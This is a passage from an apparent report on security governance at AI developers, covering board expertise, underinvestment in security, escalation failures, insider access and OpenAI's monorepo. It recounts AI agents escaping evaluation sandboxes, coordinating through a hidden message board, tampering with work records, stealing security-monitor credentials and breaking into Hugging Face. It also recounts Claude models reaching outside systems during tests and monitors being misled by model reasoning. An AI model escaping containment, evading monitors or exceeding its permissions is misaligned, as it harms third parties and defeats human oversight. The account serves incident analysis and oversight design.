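*Essays on Information Risk Management in Electronic Markets* (Kwon, 2010) contains an earlier version of the analysis that gives the size of the effect. It covers 1,462 large US companies and 232 breaches that Kwon found by searching the news. Kwon counted a company as having an IT executive at the top if one appeared among the five to nine leading executives in a database of executive pay. These companies had about 31% lower odds of a reported breach in the following year (a coefficient of −0.37 in a logistic regression). The estimate is imprecise, with a standard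 error of 0.215. It is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level, and the data are compatible with anything from a halving of the odds to a slight increase.

Kwon found a stronger relationship with the weaknesses that outside auditors reported in companies' IT controls. The odds of a reported weakness were about half as high. This result may be more useful for thinking about oversight, because an auditor can find a weakness before an attacker does.

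Neither figure proves that the executive caused the difference. A company that puts its IT chief in the top team probably cares more about IT in general and may also hire better engineers. The analysis controlled for companies' profitability and for how heavily their industries use IT, but it could not control for every difference of this kind. It also counted CIOs and CISOs together, although a CIO usually has many other responsibilities and may find security a nuisance.

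Studies of chief executives have had similar findings. *The Impact of Executives’ IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* found fewer breaches from 2005 to 2017 at companies whose chief executives had IT expertise. In *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, which covers Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018, Li, Krause and Withers (2026) found that a chief executive's IT experience and a board's links with technology firms reduced the likelihood of a breach in larger companies, compared with smaller ones. The benefit depended on size even in this sample of large companies, so it may not apply equally to a young AI developer.

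Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches*, examined breaches from 2005 to 2014 and found that companies with a technology committee were more likely to report one. Young committees accounted for most of this pattern, which faded as they became established.

There are at least two better explanations. A board may set up a committee in response to a breach or a growing threat. A committee may also help a company notice breaches that others miss. In early work, Xu, Liu and Li (2023), in *Identifying Data Breaches Timely*, found that companies with technology committees identified breaches more quickly, although they had not yet ruled out other causes.

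Frank, in *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, used much more data, with 70,606 yearly records of companies from 2004 to 2021 and 1,080 breaches. A simple comparison again linked most kinds of board expertise and committees with more breaches, and Frank suggests that companies often add them after an incident. When Frank compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as industry, having a cybersecurity committee was associated with a lower likelihood of a breach. This is better evidence in favour of committees, though a company might well create one in the same year that it hires more security staff, which could also reduce breaches.

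All these studies depend on breaches that somebody noticed and made public. A company that loses customers' records will often have to tell them. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copies a model's weights, the developer may never know, and these studies would count it as a company without a breach. There are also too few AI developers for such statistics. The research gives some support to putting knowledgeable people at the top, but it does not show how much they would help against a state.

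### What staff see their leaders do

Leaders also affect security through the example they set. *Top Management Championship and Individual Behaviour Towards Information Security* (Hu, Dinev and colleagues, 2008) surveyed former students of a university's information-systems programme working in various organisations, with 148 usable replies from 869 delivered invitations. Respondents were asked whether they thought their top managers believed in security, whether the managers took part in security work, and whether they themselves intended to follow the rules.

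Managers' beliefs had no significant direct effect on employees' attitudes or on the social expectations around security. Managers' participation did, with path coefficients of 0.43 for attitudes and 0.31 for expectations (the coefficient measures how strongly one thing predicts another once the model accounts for the rest). Those expectations were the best predictor of employees' intention to follow the rules, at 0.51, compared with 0.19 for their own attitudes. So employees seem to be influenced mainly by the people around them, who have seen what the managers do.

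*Managing Employee Compliance with Information Security Policies* (Hu, Dinev and colleagues, 2012), a later paper by the same group, also found that managers' participation shaped the organisation's culture and employees' beliefs about compliance. Neither study tracked whether people kept to the rules. In the 2008 survey, the same employees described both their managers and their own intentions, and someone who likes their employer may give flattering answers about both.

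The 2008 survey found that managers' participation had a stronger effect in organisations that value rules and formal procedures, and a research laboratory may not be one of them. Even so, employees will probably remember if a chief executive who praises security at every staff meeting asks for an exemption from the new login procedure.

### Why well-informed leaders may still underspend

Suppose the leaders of the imaginary company now know the true chance of theft, have an honest CISO, and spend $35 million on security. They may still be spending far too little from everyone else's point of view.

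The $1,000 million was the company's own loss. If a thief removed the model's safeguards and used it to attack hospitals or banks, other people would suffer too, and few of them could recover their losses from the developer. If the total loss to society is $10,000 million, the same formula gives a best budget of about $131 million, which reduces the chance of a breach to 1.4%.

Raising the security budget from $35 million to $131 million costs about $97 million and reduces society's expected loss by roughly $306 million, so it is well worth doing. But it reduces the company's own expected loss by only $31 million, so a company that counts only its own losses will refuse. Briefing its leaders will not change the decision, because they have not made a mistake.

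The developer's own loss may be smaller still if the theft stays secret. The developer keeps its copy of the weights, and customers do not leave over a theft they have not heard about. Its main loss is its lead over whoever now has the model.

Competition makes the gap wider. Security takes engineers away from other work and slows down the rest, and a developer in a close race may care more about the lost weeks than the money. If every dollar spent on security costs the company another dollar in delay, the best budget in the example falls from $35 million to about $22 million. At a RAND event, Lisa Einstein of the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that the incentive to rush products to market had weakened software security for decades and that the AI gold rush had amplified it, according to AFCEA's *AI Experts Urge Security, Model Protection and Global Cooperation*. She wanted senior leaders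 to make security a top business priority, but the model suggests they will find it easier to declare that priority than to act on it.

The table puts the illustrative cases side by side.

| Case | Spending | True chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders are well informed and count only the company's loss | $35m | 4.5% |
| Leaders think the initial chance of theft is 2%, when it is 20% | $4m | 14% |
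| Safeguards work a tenth as well as leaders believe | $35m | 15% |
| Every dollar of security also costs a dollar in delay | $22m | 6.3% |
| Leaders count the loss to society | $131m | 1.4% |

These results depend on invented numbers, and a different guess at the loss to society would change the last row a lot. But as long as outsiders bear part of the damage, a company that considers only its own losses will spend less than would be best for everyone.

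On paper, the Delaware terms on safety and security seem to require OpenAI's directors to use society's figure instead. But the terms include no method for estimating it, and the executives who draw up the budget are still running a company that is racing competitors.

### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's history offers a partial test of these explanations. In a November 2026 Reuters account carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with the company's practices said that some staff were already raising security concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They also said that employees had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board.

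These employees argued that lax controls made it relatively easy for outsiders, including foreign governments, to obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology. They cited, for example, a shared code repository that exposed the details of many projects. Some left the conversations believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, according to the same account. OpenAI said that the hacker reached only channels on Slack, its messaging service, that were open to the whole company. Both statements can be true. If OpenAI is right, the hacker did not reach more closely guarded systems, which is important, but a channel that every employee can read may still contain information a rival would want.

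That year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Three people told Reuters that he expressed concern in it that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared the memo with some of the directors after the break-in.

If this is right, at least some directors had a written warning about a particular attacker, and a recent intrusion had made the threat more concrete. Simple ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for what they did next. But they may not have believed the warning. Aschenbrenner was a researcher, not a counter-intelligence officer, and a director without a security background would have struggled to tell whether he was exaggerating. Nakasone, who could have judged, had not yet joined the board. The directors may also have agreed with the memo but thought that slowing down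 would be worse.

Some of the employees favoured that last explanation. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, also wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so tense. People who worked at OpenAI can describe its controls and the warnings, but they are less likely to know why the leaders decided as they did, and the company has not published the budgets and board minutes that might settle the question. People whose warnings went unheeded may also be more willing than others to talk to a reporter.

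OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann defended the company's record, saying that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states because it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world. She said that it takes seriously its responsibility to protect its technology, data and people, which she called "a matter of national importance". She also said that the company's recent actions showed its security programme was working, identifying risks and responding decisively, and that the company would keep strengthening its defences as threats changed.

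In response to specific complaints, OpenAI also said that it has restricted access to sensitive work and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository does not contain model weights or other critical details of its models. Three people had told Reuters that OpenAI did not regularly review the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments in which researchers test new models. OpenAI replied that it now reviews them regularly and has a strong approach to security under Stuckey, its CISO.

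Much of this describes OpenAI in late 2026, while the complaints go back to 2022, so both accounts could be largely accurate. The claim of heavy investment is also hard to assess without a figure, because the imaginary company that spends $35 million when society needs it to spend $131 million could truthfully say the same.

OpenAI's priorities seem to have shifted. One of Reuters' sources said that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced plans for another internal "security sprint". The August move came a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face. This resembles a pattern that one of the expert directors described to Lowry and colleagues, in which a board treats security briefings as a formality until somebody hacks the company. A more charitable reading is that OpenAI was responding to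 a threat that had grown. In July, outside researchers had used a rival's AI model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach some internal systems, as The Indian Express also reported.

### Microsoft and executive pay

Microsoft had far more money and security experience than any young AI developer, but its leaders still let security slip. In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to pose as legitimate users and read the email of senior US officials. In a report published in April 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, blamed the breach on a series of avoidable errors and found that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. It called on Microsoft's chief executive and board of directors to lead the change themselves, and suggested that they consider prioritizing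 security improvements over new features for a time.

Microsoft accepted responsibility for the problems described in the report. It had begun a programme called the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. The company also made part of its senior leaders' pay depend on progress against its security plans.

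Tying pay to security gives leaders who understand the risk but still prefer to launch a personal reason to act on it. They would lose pay for neglecting security, even if most of the damage from a breach fell on other people. The research supporting this is modest. Kwon et al. found fewer breaches where IT executives' bonuses and shares compared well with those of their colleagues, but they studied IT executives' pay, not a security bonus shared by all senior leaders.

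The size of an executive's security bonus probably matters less than who measures the results. An executive who earns more when the security figures improve has another reason to make them look better than they are, and a board without security expertise is unlikely to notice.

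## How warning signs reach people with authority to act

Escalation means passing a warning to someone with the authority to act on it. Directors and executives see very little of a developer's security firsthand, so they depend on others to tell them when something is wrong. Without those warnings, a board that has set and funded a sensible security goal could still learn of a break-in from the news.

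### From noticing a problem to stopping the work

In the earlier example, former contractors could still log in to a server that held model weights. Before anyone closes their accounts, an employee has to notice that the accounts still work. She has to realise that this is serious and know whom to tell, and the person she tells has to be able and willing to act.

Ordinary problems can stop a warning sign from being noticed, reported or acted on. If nobody has the job of reading a server's login records, nobody will notice suspicious contractor accounts. An employee who does see them may assume they are harmless leftovers, like dozens she has seen before. If she thinks they are dangerous, she may not know whether to tell the security team, the head of research or the manager who hired the contractors, or she may keep quiet because she expects to be punished for reporting them. The person she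 tells may not have the authority to take the server offline, or may not want to do so in the week of a launch.

Suppose, as an illustration, that each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the problem leads to action is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, although each step looks fairly reliable. A perfect alarm, which guarantees that somebody notices, raises this only to 51%. Extra witnesses also help, but if they all report to one manager who acts on 80% of serious warnings, the chance of action cannot exceed 80%. In a real company the steps are not independent, because a team in a hurry will probably be bad at several of them at once.

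### What OpenAI staff saw before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of several models' hacking abilities. The technical report OpenAI published on 26 August describes in fair detail what the company's staff saw and did.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The agents' activity continued through June |
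| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal software service | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and withdrew the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
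| 8–13 July | Agents got out again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Staff did not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity | Responders began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | Investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

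OpenAI saw the agents' activity in late May, soon after they began leaving one another notes on 12 May and more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has not said which team saw the activity, how serious the team thought it was or whom the team told, so outsiders cannot tell whether the warning failed because of poor judgement or because it went to the wrong people.

The nature of the problem may have made both mistakes easier to make. Models often cheat at tasks during training, so a researcher who sees this every week could easily add an agent's strange behaviour to a list of things to fix later. A security engineer who saw the same agent on the internet might have called it a breach. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit its categories of safety incident and security incident.

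On 27 June, by contrast, the alarm worked and the responders correctly identified the cause, including the message board. They then decided that the evaluation could continue. Their decision is understandable because the evaluation was meant to test how well the agents could hack, so an alert about suspicious network activity could look like a sign that the test was going as planned.

It is harder to understand why the responders' findings did not reach the people in charge. The responders knew about the message board on 27 June. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders of the outage response did not know that the board existed or that the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI has not explained why. The on-call staff may simply have closed the alert and gone on to the next one.

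Without that history, the leaders treated 5 July as a fault in one piece of software. Their staff blocked the weakness and reported it to the software's maker, which was a sensible but incomplete response. A leader who also knew about May and June would have seen that agents had repeatedly got past their restrictions over six weeks, and would have had a much stronger reason to keep the evaluations stopped. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

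OpenAI also took some time to stop all work involving this family of models once it knew of the problem. Staff had reported by 23 July that the shutdown was complete, but on 29 July the company found and stopped one more version that was still in light use.

OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, it wrote that they "should have" and admitted that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. The record supports the blog post's account, which is closer to an admission of error.

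Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were, because a timeline of an accident leaves out the hundreds of alerts that did not matter. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the number of similar alerts its staff correctly dismissed that summer, so it is hard to say whether the decision of 27 June was careless or a reasonable guess that turned out badly.

### What the outside investigators examined

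OpenAI brought in the non-profits METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's premises. The investigators identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

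Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked Wijk and colleagues to look only at 7 to 13 July. The web version of their report gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Even the longer period leaves out the sighting in May and the week after the attack, when OpenAI had not yet connected its own agents to the break-in. The shorter period also leaves out the decision of 27 June and the response of 5 July.

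The investigators studied the agents' behaviour, and their report is valuable on that subject. It also makes OpenAI's failure to notice more striking, because there were 70,000 messages. But the investigators did not set out to learn why staff failed to pass on what they knew. OpenAI is almost the only source on that question, and it has an obvious interest in how the events are described.

More evidence may come out. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Emails from late May would probably show who knew what. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents at AI developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.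 METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

### OpenAI's new escalation rules

In August OpenAI said it would add a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing plan for safety incidents. Much of the procedure relies on automated monitors that read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the notes it writes to itself as it works through a problem. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

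| Decision | What OpenAI announced | Status in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When staff must escalate | A list of behaviours at each level of severity, with a response for each | In development |
| How quickly they hear | A notification within 30 minutes of a monitor's finding, and a page at any hour for the most severe | In use, with the 30 minutes as a goal |
| Who must respond | Specified teams, including security and safety staff | OpenAI had still to specify them |
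| Who may stop a run | The staff who receive the page | In use |
| When they are expected to pause it | When they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a most severe alert is false | In use |
| Who may approve a restart | A defined holder of that decision | OpenAI had still to define it |
| What happens if nobody answers | Automatic shutdown | In development |

The alert on 27 June was true. If the 30-minute rule had applied then, the on-call staff would have had to establish that the alert was false, not just know its cause, for the evaluation to continue.

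That holds only for the most severe alerts, such as OpenAI's example of the violation of a critical security boundary. If someone had put the June alert in a lower category, the staff would have been about as free to use their own judgement as before. How much the new rule changes therefore depends on which behaviours OpenAI lists at each level, and it had not finished that list.

The time allowed for the decision is added to the time allowed for the notification, so an hour could pass between a monitor's finding and a pause. That would have been quick enough in July, when the agents regained internet access early on the 8th and obtained their first secrets from Hugging Face a little over three days later. Faster agents might do serious damage within the hour, and OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

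### Whether the new rules work

The main evidence is a test by OpenAI. The company says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity in July and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is probably a real improvement, because OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the evaluations at the time.

But OpenAI tested the system on an incident it had already studied closely. During that investigation, it had also adjusted its monitoring techniques to catch more of the behaviour involved. If the deployed monitors benefited from that work, the test was easier than detecting a new kind of misbehaviour will be.

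The test also covers only the first step of escalation. OpenAI's alarm worked on 27 June, but escalation failed afterwards, when people had to judge the warning and pass it on. To find out whether those steps had improved, a board could order a drill in which someone plants a convincing alarm at two in the morning, during an expensive run, to see whether the on-call staff pause the run. The board could also ask how many severe alerts there had been, how long each decision took, and who approved every restart. OpenAI's August accounts contain no such figures.

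There are also reasons not to rely too heavily on the monitors. When Anthropic tested a set of monitors on its own incidents (described below), they missed one because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A different set, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. At OpenAI, agents tried to tamper with records of their work. The company says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use, but the agents did obtain credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool.

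### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests on 23 July. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what its models had done. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations built by an outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake.

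The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff found a batch of transcripts that Anthropic's first search had missed. The batch contained an even older incident, from January 2026.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, fewer than one in 50. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The four incidents took place in seven runs, so the first scan produced about 1.3 million flags for every run involved in an incident. The scan was deliberately broad, and no company would page people for every flag it produced. The figures still show why human reviewers cannot examine every alert, and why those who examine many come to expect the next one to be false.

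Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic in August and found its answers inadequate. In his reply, Casar (2026) argued that nothing Anthropic had told him suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He asked whether anybody at Anthropic or the security firm Irregular had noticed strange activity in the test environments before 23 July, and who was responsible for reading the network logs. He also complained that Anthropic had not fully answered his question about when staff must report incidents to the company's leaders, the people affected and the government.

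Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) largely supports his point about detection. In it, the company called the incidents partly a failure of operational security. It had spent months strengthening its defences and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but in doing so it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Staff monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time. For the rest, they generally ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

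Anthropic said that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, because the models had no need to break out of anything. This is true of its own network's defences, but a developer's management is also responsible for overseeing its partners, because the developer chooses them and gives them models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it now asks partners to check that each environment is sealed before a test and to monitor every run.

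Anthropic compares fairly well with OpenAI on speed after the event. It started looking within two days of a competitor's bad news, a week later reported what it had found, and itself told the public about the fourth incident. It compares less well on detection. Someone at OpenAI saw the problem in May, though the warning got lost, whereas nobody at Anthropic is known to have seen anything until the company went looking.

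Anthropic has also had trouble with human judgement. Reviewers in its training programme, which is separate from the incidents, sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so models learned from those tasks for longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Its new monitor for evaluations blocks a dangerous action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic's post does not specify which executive that person must then tell, or how soon, so part of Casar's question remains open.

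Leaders who are warned quickly may get a mistaken account of what happened. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, the company withdrew the second claim as too strong. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. A board that had read only the July version might have had the internet connection fixed and done nothing more.

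### Whether staff can speak up

Even a good procedure is of little use if employees expect to lose their jobs for following it. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers whose letter to its oversight bodies was discussed earlier. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

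A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the story's source, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the staff wanted to see Signal messages to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three outside investigators, whom they suspected of leaking. Some of the chats were set to delete themselves. A week later OpenAI dismissed the three researchers.

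OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the three had described in their letter, that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. The company told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has not published the details and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

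All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak says communicating with METR was his job, and that a manager told him, with nothing in writing, that he was fired for how he did it. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni understood OpenAI to be accusing him of leaking its intellectual property.

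Wang's case is different. She says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says she asked it to remove the access almost a year earlier, but nobody did. She also says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it at once. OpenAI replied that it had no problem with the access itself. If her account is right, the company left an unneeded permission in place for months after an employee pointed it out, a small failure of escalation.

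Nobody outside the company can tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect. It had a legitimate reason to investigate, because a new model design is a secret that a rival would want. But the researchers cannot answer an accusation whose details they say they have never received.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates criticism. On 11 September Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy to be allowed to say so (quoted in The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). A day earlier Balesni had posted that he put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Both kept their jobs for another three weeks. Korbak had also argued inside the company that METR needed more access, while Mia Glaese, the vice-president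 of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property. That disagreement fits both sides' accounts of the dismissals.

The dispute could affect other employees whichever side is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. His account is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute, but the fear would be understandable. Unless employees know which rule the three broke, their safest course is to avoid outside investigators altogether, including those the company has invited in.

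OpenAI has had a similar dispute before. In April 2024 it dismissed, over an alleged leak, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned some directors about Chinese spying. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Two disputed cases do not prove that OpenAI punishes people for warnings, but its employees have probably heard of both and may suspect that it does.

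A clear rule about what staff may tell outsiders would reduce the fear without revealing the secrets. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access to its offices and systems much like an employee's. It told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories, such as model architectures, that it considered too likely to leak. An Anthropic engineer who talks to METR therefore has a fairly good idea of what they may share. OpenAI has tried a similar arrangement with METR and Redwood and says it will announce longer collaborations.

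### Legal protection for people who report concerns

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, protects employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a violation of the act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the matter. The largest developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

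The last of these duties could help a board considerably, because it gives directors a source of bad news that does not depend on the executives' goodwill. But the threshold is high, since a catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The OpenAI team that saw a few agents on the internet in May would have struggled to claim a risk of that size, and early warnings usually look about as minor. The act's list of protected recipients also omits journalists and private evaluators such as METR, so an employee in Korbak's position would have to rely on another law or his employer's rules for protection.

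## Staff access, open research habits and insider risk

A new researcher at an AI developer needs a lot of access in her first week. Suppose one joins in January to clean training data. Her manager requests the same permissions as a colleague has, because that is quicker than working out what she needs, so she also receives whatever access the colleague has accumulated over three years. In June she moves to a team that trains models, and her new manager requests more permissions, but nobody cancels the old ones. By the time she joins a third project, she can use her account to open the code, documents and message channels of all three.

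Staff can keep access they no longer need without anyone being obviously careless. A researcher who lacks access she needs will soon complain because she cannot work, but she has no reason to mention access she doesn't need. Cancelling her old permissions might break a program that still runs under her name. Her former manager knows best that she no longer needs the training data, but is no longer responsible for her. Even asking to have access removed may not help, if Jasmine Wang is right about how long she kept her access to an executive's email at OpenAI.

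Each person given access they don't need adds to the risk of theft or misuse. Suppose 30 people need to know about a new training method, and each of their accounts has a one-in-1,000 chance of being stolen or misused in a given year. The chance that this happens to at least one account is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. If 3,000 people can read about the method, the chance is about 95%. This calculation assumes the accounts are independent, but in practice one flaw in a login system can expose many of them at once. Even so, a company that lets everyone read everything is relying on thousands of people and devices to stay trustworthy.

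### Why developers keep research open

Many leaders know this and keep research open anyway. AI research grew up in universities, where people discuss unfinished work freely, and The Indian Express reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to preserve some of that openness to attract staff and encourage breakthroughs. BestHub's *Inside OpenAI*, a second-hand account, says that research directions there come from individual curiosity and that nearly all communication happens on Slack. Researchers who choose their own directions need to see what their colleagues are doing.

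The alternative is need-to-know access, under which staff see only what their current work requires. This has drawbacks. A researcher who cannot search another team's notes may spend a month on a problem that team has already solved. An engineer may never see an experiment in which she would have spotted a mistake. Managers also have to decide in advance who needs what, which is hard in research because nobody knows which results will turn out to be useful.

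Nobody has published a good measurement of these burdens. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), RAND's follow-up to its report on model weights, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues consulted 20 experts and found them sharply divided over measures that would slow research. Both sides mostly accepted that the danger was real and that strict measures would be a heavy burden. They disagreed about whether the protection justified the burden, which depends on how valuable the company's secrets are. That is a judgement for management, and a security team cannot make it alone.

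The secrets are probably worth a great deal. According to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, stealing a year's worth of methods would help a rival about as much as nearly tripling its stock of chips. The rival would still need the engineers and computers to use those methods.

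### RAND's levels for research secrets

The follow-up report defines a separate scale for research secrets, with five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). These correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights, and each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of what the developer adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
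| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intruders on important devices and networks | Very small |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Access by job role, sensitive research shared only with relevant teams, exit procedures for leavers, protection for whistleblowers | Small |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal labels for sensitive documents, separate compartments with lists of who may enter, screening of new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
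| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Encryption between compartments, two-person access to the most sensitive work, strict travel rules, remote work only from approved places | Reshapes the company |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated buildings, government-style clearance, no remote work, nobody with access to two top compartments | Severe, with no exceptions for convenience |

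A compartment is a body of information that only people on a list may access. It is meant to limit the damage any one person or account can do. At ISL4, even a spy whom a foreign government has placed on the staff should be able to reach only one part of the company's research.

Compartmentalizing access matters more for research secrets than for weights, because the secrets are small and scattered. Securing the code for a training method doesn't protect a slide that describes it, and a researcher can reveal the idea in conversation, without using a computer. The experts therefore worried most about people, including honest employees who say too much at a conference. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

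A developer can be at different security levels for its weights and its research secrets. The estimates that put leading companies at around SL3 used the scale for weights, so they do not measure how well those companies protect their methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already have many of the measures in the two lower levels, but they did not inspect any company. They also do not try to decide which secrets deserve protection, and some methods may do more good if published.

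### OpenAI's shared repository

OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, or monorepo. A monorepo lets an engineer find any piece of code, reuse it, and change it everywhere at once. It suits AI coding agents even better, because they work by searching code and tracing how its parts fit together.

Access to a single shared repository is hard to divide, which is a weakness. On GitHub, which OpenAI uses, a company can decide which repositories an account may read, but those permissions can't hide one folder from someone who can read the rest of the repository (Plumb, 2026, *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*). GitHub can also require a second person to approve any change, which protects the code from sabotage but doesn't stop copying.

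This explains why staff complained to OpenAI's leaders about the repository. According to the Reuters account in The Indian Express, anyone with access to the code could see sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The account's five sources said the company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where a determined intruder could find crucial information. If they are right, OpenAI at that time lacked one of the basic measures of ISL2, sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it.

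The repository's size and complexity may once have given it some protection, because an intruder might have needed weeks to find anything valuable. AI agents can now read through it quickly, so a habit that was tolerable in 2022 has become riskier.

OpenAI responded that its most sensitive work is mostly in separate repositories and that the shared one holds no weights or other critical details. Separating the work is the right kind of remedy because GitHub's permissions apply to whole repositories. But people familiar with the company's systems told the Wall Street Journal that the shared repository was a large store of OpenAI's algorithmic secrets, the methods that make its models faster and more efficient. They agreed that it probably did not contain weights, according to *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, the Journal article as carried by Mint.

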